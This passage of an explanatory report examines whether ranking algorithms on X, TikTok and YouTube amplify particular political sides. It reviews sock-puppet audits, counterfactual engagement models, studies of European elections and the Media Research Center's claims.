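Researchers could isolate stance by comparing the scores that X's published ranker gives to posts that differ only in political side, but such pairs are hard to write. Swapping "Trump" for "Biden", for example, can also change whether a sentence is true or surprising. People from both parties would need to rate the pairs beforehand, so that researchers could drop any in which one post seemed more provocative or less plausible.

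Accounts set up to differ in politics can also differ in other ways. *Blocking of counter-partisan accounts drives political assortment on Twitter* describes an experiment in which partisan bot accounts reposted material from news outlets and politicians on their own side. The researchers acknowledge that the Republican accounts may therefore also have shared lower-quality information.

Another option is to randomise what accounts post. Pearl shows that an experiment can estimate a direct effect by randomising both the cause and the intermediate variable. Researchers could create several hundred accounts and randomly assign each a political side and a tone. The table gives invented results for such an experiment.

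| Average gain from ranking | Calm posts | Agitating posts |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning accounts | 2 viewers | 10 viewers |
| Right-leaning accounts | 2 viewers | 14 viewers |

Here calm accounts get the same number of viewers whichever side they are on, but agitating accounts on the right get four more viewers than those on the left. Ranking rewards agitation on both sides, but more on the right. This result would not show whether X's rules or users' reactions caused the difference, because opponents might reply more to one side's posts.

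New accounts reach few people, so the experiment would need to be large or last long enough for them to build an audience. It would also expose real people to deliberately provocative posts from fake accounts. Researchers could avoid fake accounts by recruiting existing users from both sides and randomly choosing whether each one publishes a calm or a provocative version of a post. This would not randomise anyone's politics, but it would test whether the same change in tone brings the same reward on both sides.

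The platform's own records would be even more informative. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's essay on amplification, a company could track how many views a group would have received under each algorithm, whichever one it actually used. If X also recorded each post's predicted reactions, score and final position, researchers could look for changes that the scoring formula does not explain. A boost like the one in the owner world would show up as a higher score or position than the predictions and published rules would produce.

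The predictions could also favour one side. Researchers could test this by taking posts that the model gave a 2% chance of a reply and comparing how often users replied to the left-wing and right-wing ones. If users replied to 2% of the left-wing posts but only 1% of the right-wing ones, the model would be overestimating replies to right-wing posts and ranking those posts too high. This test would cover only posts that X had shown to users.

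## Does the explanation hold on other platforms and after 2024?

The idea that ranking rewards behaviour holds only partly outside X, and nobody can yet say whether it holds after 2024. If it is right, the side that gains should change as behaviour changes between platforms, countries and years. In France and Germany, parties at both extremes have done better than the centre, which is consistent with this. But on TikTok in 2024, accounts trained on Republican videos saw more of their own side than accounts trained on Democratic videos saw of theirs, and popularity did not explain the difference. Democrats went into opposition in January 2025, which should have changed the gap on X, but the figures published since then do not separate the effect of ranking from other causes.

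### TikTok during the 2024 US election

TikTok fills its ranked feed almost entirely with recommended videos, so researchers have no chronological feed to use as a baseline. In *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) instead compared sock puppets with opposite political histories.

From 30 April 2024, the researchers set up 21 new accounts a week on phones that appeared to be in New York, Texas or Georgia. They first trained most accounts by having them watch up to 400 videos from Democratic or Republican channels, for a minute each. The accounts then spent six days watching the ranked feed, at ten videos an hour and at most ten seconds per video, whatever the content. Some runs failed or ended early, and the remaining 323 of 567 supplied 284,093 recommendations. An earlier version of the paper, *TikTok's recommendations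 skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2025), gave a total of about 394,000 videos, including those used for training.

Republican accounts received about 11.5% more content favouring their own party than Democratic accounts did (11.8% in the earlier version). Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more content favouring the other party. These differences are probably in percentage points, because in the paper's detailed breakdown opposing content makes up 17.1% of what Democratic accounts received and 8.1% of what Republican accounts received, which is more than twice as much.

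The accounts all behaved the same way, so the habits of real Democrats and Republicans cannot explain the result. But the two sets of accounts may have been trained differently. Although the researchers paired Democratic and Republican channels by followers and likes, 8 of the 12 Democratic channels belonged to office holders, while the Republican channels more often belonged to independent creators. If TikTok groups users by the kind of creator they watch, it may have treated the two sets of accounts differently for reasons other than politics.

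The researchers could judge a video's politics only from its transcript, and just 22.8% of the unique videos had one. To check whether this distorted the results, students watched samples of videos without transcripts. A smaller share of these were political than of the videos with transcripts, but the political ones had a similar partisan mix. The missing transcripts therefore probably did not create the gap, although the main analysis leaves out anything a video expressed through pictures or music.

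### What likes and shares could explain

Republican videos might simply have been more popular. To test this, Ibrahim and colleagues built 48 counterfactual models, each of which estimates what the accounts would have seen if TikTok had chosen videos by popularity alone. A model based on likes works as follows:

1. For a given week, take all the videos that the accounts had seen by then.
2. Rescale the number of likes so that the least-liked video scores 0 and the most-liked scores 1.
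3. Draw as many videos as an account saw that week, giving videos with higher scores a proportionally higher chance.
4. Subtract the Democratic share of the draw from the Republican share.
5. Repeat the draw 100 times and compare the average with the real feeds.

Suppose a pool holds equal numbers of Republican and Democratic videos, and the Republican videos' scores average 0.12 while the Democratic videos' average 0.10. An average draw would be 54.5% Republican and 45.5% Democratic, so likes would produce a gap of nine percentage points. If the real gap were 20 points, likes would explain less than half of it.

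Other models used views, comments, shares, followers, a channel's total likes or its verification status, and some combined several of these. Because ranking affects how many likes a video gets, the researchers also tried likes per recommendation. Some versions gave newer videos more weight. The real gap was about 20 points. Every model produced a much smaller one, and many produced a gap in favour of Democrats.

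The pool contained only videos that TikTok had already recommended, so if ranking favoured Republican videos, the pool would have leaned Republican too. That should have made the gap easier to reproduce, but the models still failed to reproduce it. This is good evidence that public engagement figures do not explain the result.

It is much weaker evidence against the behavioural-incentive explanation, because engagement counts do not measure posting style. Two videos can have the same number of likes even if one explains a tax plan and the other calls a rival a traitor. If people watch the attack video to the end but skip the one about the tax plan, TikTok may promote the attack, and matching the videos on likes would not remove that advantage.

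The earlier version of the paper estimates how strong such a hidden signal would need to be. On a combined measure of comments, likes, views and shares, Republican videos led by about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, enough to explain 5.7% of the gap. They would need a lead at least 9.4 times as large on the hidden signal, or around 30 times as large under other assumptions about how the signal varies between videos. Watch time is an obvious candidate, since TikTok can record it for every viewer and does not publish it, though Ibrahim and colleagues argued that such a signal was unlikely to exist.

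### Attacks on Democrats

The extra opposing content in Democratic accounts' feeds was mainly attacks on Democrats. Videos that praised the other party were about equally rare in the feeds of Democratic and Republican accounts.

| Opposing content | Democratic accounts | Republican accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Videos supporting the other party | 2.9% | 2.3% |
| Videos attacking the account's own party | 14.2% | 5.8% |

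This partly fits the idea that the algorithm rewards conflict. Among the unique videos that the researchers classified, 77% of Republican-aligned videos were attacks, compared with 64% of Democratic-aligned ones. A system that promoted all attacks equally would therefore have helped Republicans more.

But such a system should also have shown Republican accounts plenty of attacks on Republicans. Attacks on Democrats crossed party lines more often than any other type of video, even after the researchers controlled for engagement. Either TikTok treated the two kinds of attack differently, or they differed in some way the study did not measure. For example, there may have been more attacks on Democrats to show, or they may have held viewers' attention better.

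The comments do not support the idea that replies from opponents explain the difference, as they might on X. Republican-aligned comments made up 12.9% of those sampled under Democratic videos, and Democratic-aligned comments made up 8.5% of those under Republican videos. This gap was not significant, and the explanation would require the larger share of opposing comments to be under Republican videos. Opponents could still have watched one party's videos more than the other's without commenting.

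Democrats held the presidency throughout the study, and the party out of power tends to attack more. The published data cannot show whether attacks on Republicans gained the same advantage once Republicans were in power. Testing this would have meant repeating the experiment after January 2025. The researchers had planned to continue until then, but TikTok stepped up its detection of automated accounts after 11 November. In *TikTok disproportionately served anti-Democratic videos during the 2024 election, study finds* (2026), Dolan quotes Yasir Zaki, one of the researchers, as saying that the study documented "a pattern in outcomes, not intent".

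### YouTube in the United States and France

In 2023, four of the TikTok study's six authors published *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*. That result, the opposite of the lean they later found on TikTok, counts against the idea that every large platform's ranking favours the right.

*From institutional journalism to political extremes* (Figeac, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2026) cites work from 2024 which concluded that users' preferences explained most of the variation in partisan viewing, and that recommendations had a moderating effect. This is consistent with the 2023 finding, because a system can lean to one side and still show partisans less extreme material than they would choose for themselves.

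Figeac and colleagues studied what YouTube recommends before it has learned anything about a user. Between 17 January and 10 April 2022, during the French presidential campaign, their software opened YouTube's French news section more than 12,000 times with no viewing history. Each time, it watched a random video for about five minutes and then let autoplay choose four more. The researchers recorded 1.31 million recommendations and labelled the 1,000 most common sources by hand.

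| Politicians' affiliation | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Far left | 444,116 |
| Left | 480 |
| Centre | 643 |
| Right | 292 |
| Far right | 150,927 |

The far left received almost three times as many recommendations as the far right, and the three groups in the middle received almost none. A preference for the right would not produce this pattern. A reward for confrontational videos could produce it if politicians at both extremes made more of them, but Figeac and colleagues did not measure tone.

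They also could not tell how far the pattern reflected the supply of videos. Only five of the labelled channels belonged to the moderate left and two to the centre, so YouTube may have had few moderate politicians' channels to recommend. Political labels applied only to people who published on YouTube themselves, so an interview with a minister on a television channel would have counted as television. This could make the governing centre look less visible than it was.

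The imbalance was present in the first set of recommendations and grew only slightly as autoplay continued. Watching one far-left or far-right video made another from the same side more likely, but this mostly preserved the original imbalance.

The behavioural-incentive explanation can seem to fit results that favour the left in one country, the right in another and both extremes in a third, because one can always assume that each platform rewards whatever its most visible politicians do. Such results support the explanation only if researchers measure that behaviour separately and show that it predicts who gains.

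### German politicians on TikTok

Solovev, Drolsbach and colleagues (2025), in *TikTok Rewards Divisive Political Messaging During the 2025 German Federal Election*, did measure how accounts behaved. They collected 25,292 videos from 727 accounts of German politicians and parties between May 2024 and election day, 23 February 2025. They used language models to label each video's transcript for emotion, hostility towards other groups and attempts to seem relatable.

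Hostile videos got 37.2% more views than otherwise similar ones and 79.2% more comments. Highly relatable videos got 36.5% fewer views than those that made little attempt to be relatable. Hostility appeared in 78% of videos from the far-right AfD and 61% of those from the far-left party Die Linke, compared with 49% overall. The parties at both extremes were therefore more likely to post hostile videos, which tended to get more views.

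But these differences in style explain only part of their success. With tone, length and other features held constant, AfD videos still got 128% more views than those from the centre-left SPD, and Die Linke's got 125% more. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the AfD's heavier use of hostility alone would bring it only about 9% more views than average.

The adjusted gap between the far left and the far right is only about 2%, which is evidence against a simple preference for the right. Most of the gap between the extremes and the centre remains unexplained. Popularity may explain much of that gap, since the regression did not include follower numbers and the far-left and far-right parties both did well among young voters. Views come from followers and searches as well as ranking, and the researchers make no causal claim.

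### X before the German election

Prama, Bagchi and colleagues (2025), in *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election*, recorded the ranked feed itself and accounted for how often each party posted. From 3 to 31 January 2025, they ran two almost identical puppet accounts that followed the same 64 politicians, seven to nine from each of eight parties. Every half hour, they saved the first 35 posts in each account's feed.

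The table compares each party's share of all politicians' posts with its share of the politicians' posts shown in the ranked feed. The last column shows how many extra times a typical post appeared in a puppet's feed, after adjusting for views, likes, reposts, quotes, replies and whether the puppet followed the author.

| Party | Share of posts written | Share in ranked feed | Extra appearances per post |
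|---|---|---|---|
| BSW (left-wing populist) | 1.4% | 10.6% | 3.97 |
| SPD (centre-left) | 12.5% | 1.0% | −0.13 (not significant) |
| Greens | 23.3% | 5.2% | −0.04 (not significant) |
| CDU (centre-right) | 13.5% | 9.9% | 0.20 |
| AfD (far right) | 15.2% | 37.9% | 1.09 |

The AfD appeared two and a half times as often as its posting would predict, and the BSW more than seven times as often. The BSW's figure is partly due to the study's design. The puppets followed 7 of the 13 BSW accounts in the data but 8 of the 67 AfD accounts, and a ranked feed includes posts from followed accounts. The BSW still comes first in the regression, which accounts for this difference.

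The adjusted results do not follow the parties' left-right order. The CSU, the CDU's conservative sister party in Bavaria, had a larger advantage (1.30) than the AfD, which is further right. The results also do not show that X ranked posts by party, because Prama and colleagues did not measure tone and party affiliation added little to the model. The model explained about 7% of the variation in appearances with party affiliation and 6% without it.

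Likes depend partly on ranking, so adjusting for them may also remove some of the advantage the researchers were trying to measure.

Musk's involvement is another possible explanation for the AfD's result. He began publicly supporting the party on 20 December 2024, and AfD posts received about twice as much engagement in January as they had between mid-November and mid-December. Some of the increase probably came from the approaching election. Musk's account appeared in the puppets' feeds more often than any other.

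### Feeds elsewhere in Europe

In 2025, Sky News set up nine new X accounts to imitate left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral British users. It collected 90,000 posts from their ranked feeds over two weeks, and more than 60% of the political content came from right-wing accounts, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists.

The Finnish think tank Sitra studied the feeds of 18- to 24-year-olds on TikTok, Instagram and X in France, Romania and Finland. On average, right-leaning political content appeared 58% more often than left-leaning content, according to Politis' *Study Finds TikTok, Instagram And X Push More Right-Wing Content*.

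Both results suggest that the right is prominent in young or new users' feeds well beyond the United States. But they don't show that the algorithms amplify the right, because right-wing accounts may have posted more.

Comparing countries could still help test the explanation. Labour governed the United Kingdom in 2025, so if algorithms reward the opposition's attacks, that could help explain the right's lead that Sky News found. Finland has had a right-wing government since 2023, so if opposition attacks drive the gap, the right's lead should be smaller there than in countries where the left governs. Sitra's figure cannot show whether it is, because it averages three countries and three platforms together.

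### Democrats in opposition

The change of US president in January 2025 allows a more direct test. If ranking on X rewards attacks, Democrats' amplification should have risen relative to Republicans' once Democrats were in opposition.

Before the change, Republicans clearly got more attention than Democrats. In *On Elon Musk’s X, Republicans Go Viral as Democrats Disappear*, Harwell and Merrill reviewed months of data on the 100 members and committees of Congress that tweeted most, half from each party. Republicans wrote almost all the posts that spread exceptionally widely, and they also posted more and gained more followers.

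The Republican lead does not seem to have reversed afterwards. Quorum, a company that tracks politicians' communications, examined 618,545 posts by members of the Congress that began in January 2025. According to its report, *2025 Congress on X*, Republicans had overtaken Democrats on the platform in 2024 and widened the gap in 2025. This may be evidence against the idea that the advantage goes to whichever party is in opposition, but it is limited because neither analysis measures amplification. Republicans could have widened their lead by posting more or attracting more followers, even if ranking had begun to favour Democrats' posts.

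Changes to X's algorithm make a simple before-and-after comparison harder, but one of them could help to test the explanation. In July 2026, X changed its use of predicted replies and, according to Nikita Bier, greatly reduced ragebait. If Bier is right, and agitating posts had been producing much of the political gap, the gap should then have narrowed sharply. However, Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* reports that its writer had noticed no such improvement in their own feed.

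### The claim that X boosts congressional Democrats

The Media Research Center, a conservative organisation that monitors the news media and technology companies, argues that X favours the left. In August 2025, its vice-president, Schneider, and two colleagues wrote in *Can't Blame Jack Dorsey This Time* (Schneider, 2025) that X was still promoting Democratic members of Congress at Republicans' expense. They said Musk could no longer blame his predecessor, Jack Dorsey, or the "radical programmers" who had stayed on after the takeover.

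The article follows up a 2024 analysis that gave each member of Congress a visibility score from 0 to 100. According to the Washington Examiner's *X boosts radicals on the Left and considers Schumer ‘King of Congress’*, that analysis ranked Chuck Schumer, the Democratic Senate leader, as "King of Congress" and Maxine Waters, another Democrat, as the least toxic member of the House.

The scores came from Grok, X's own chatbot. Media Research Center's *Sen. J.D. Vance* lists the four parts of the score and the weights that Grok gave them:

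| Part of the score | Weight |
|---|---|
| Mass appeal (diversity of followers) | 38% |
| Reputation | 30% |
| Toxicity | 21% |
| Follower retention | 11% |

This method does not isolate the effect of ranking. It relies on a chatbot's account of how X works, and chatbots can produce precise figures with no basis in the system they describe. Even if X calculated such a score, the score would be one possible influence on reach, not a measure of reach.

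A higher score for Democrats would not prove political bias either. If they scored well because they were less toxic and had more varied followers, X would be rewarding conduct, much as the behavioural-incentive explanation proposes, but the left would benefit.

A month later, the Media Research Center extended its claim to the news media. Its *X Includes Zero Right-Leaning Media Outlets* (2025) says, citing a study of X's published code, that X boosts outlets such as the New York Times and CNN and punishes Fox News and Newsmax. But Gauthier and colleagues found that ranking demoted liberal and conservative outlets alike in real feeds from 2023. X could have changed its treatment of news by 2025, but code alone cannot show which outlets gain, because the ranking depends on predictions learned from users.
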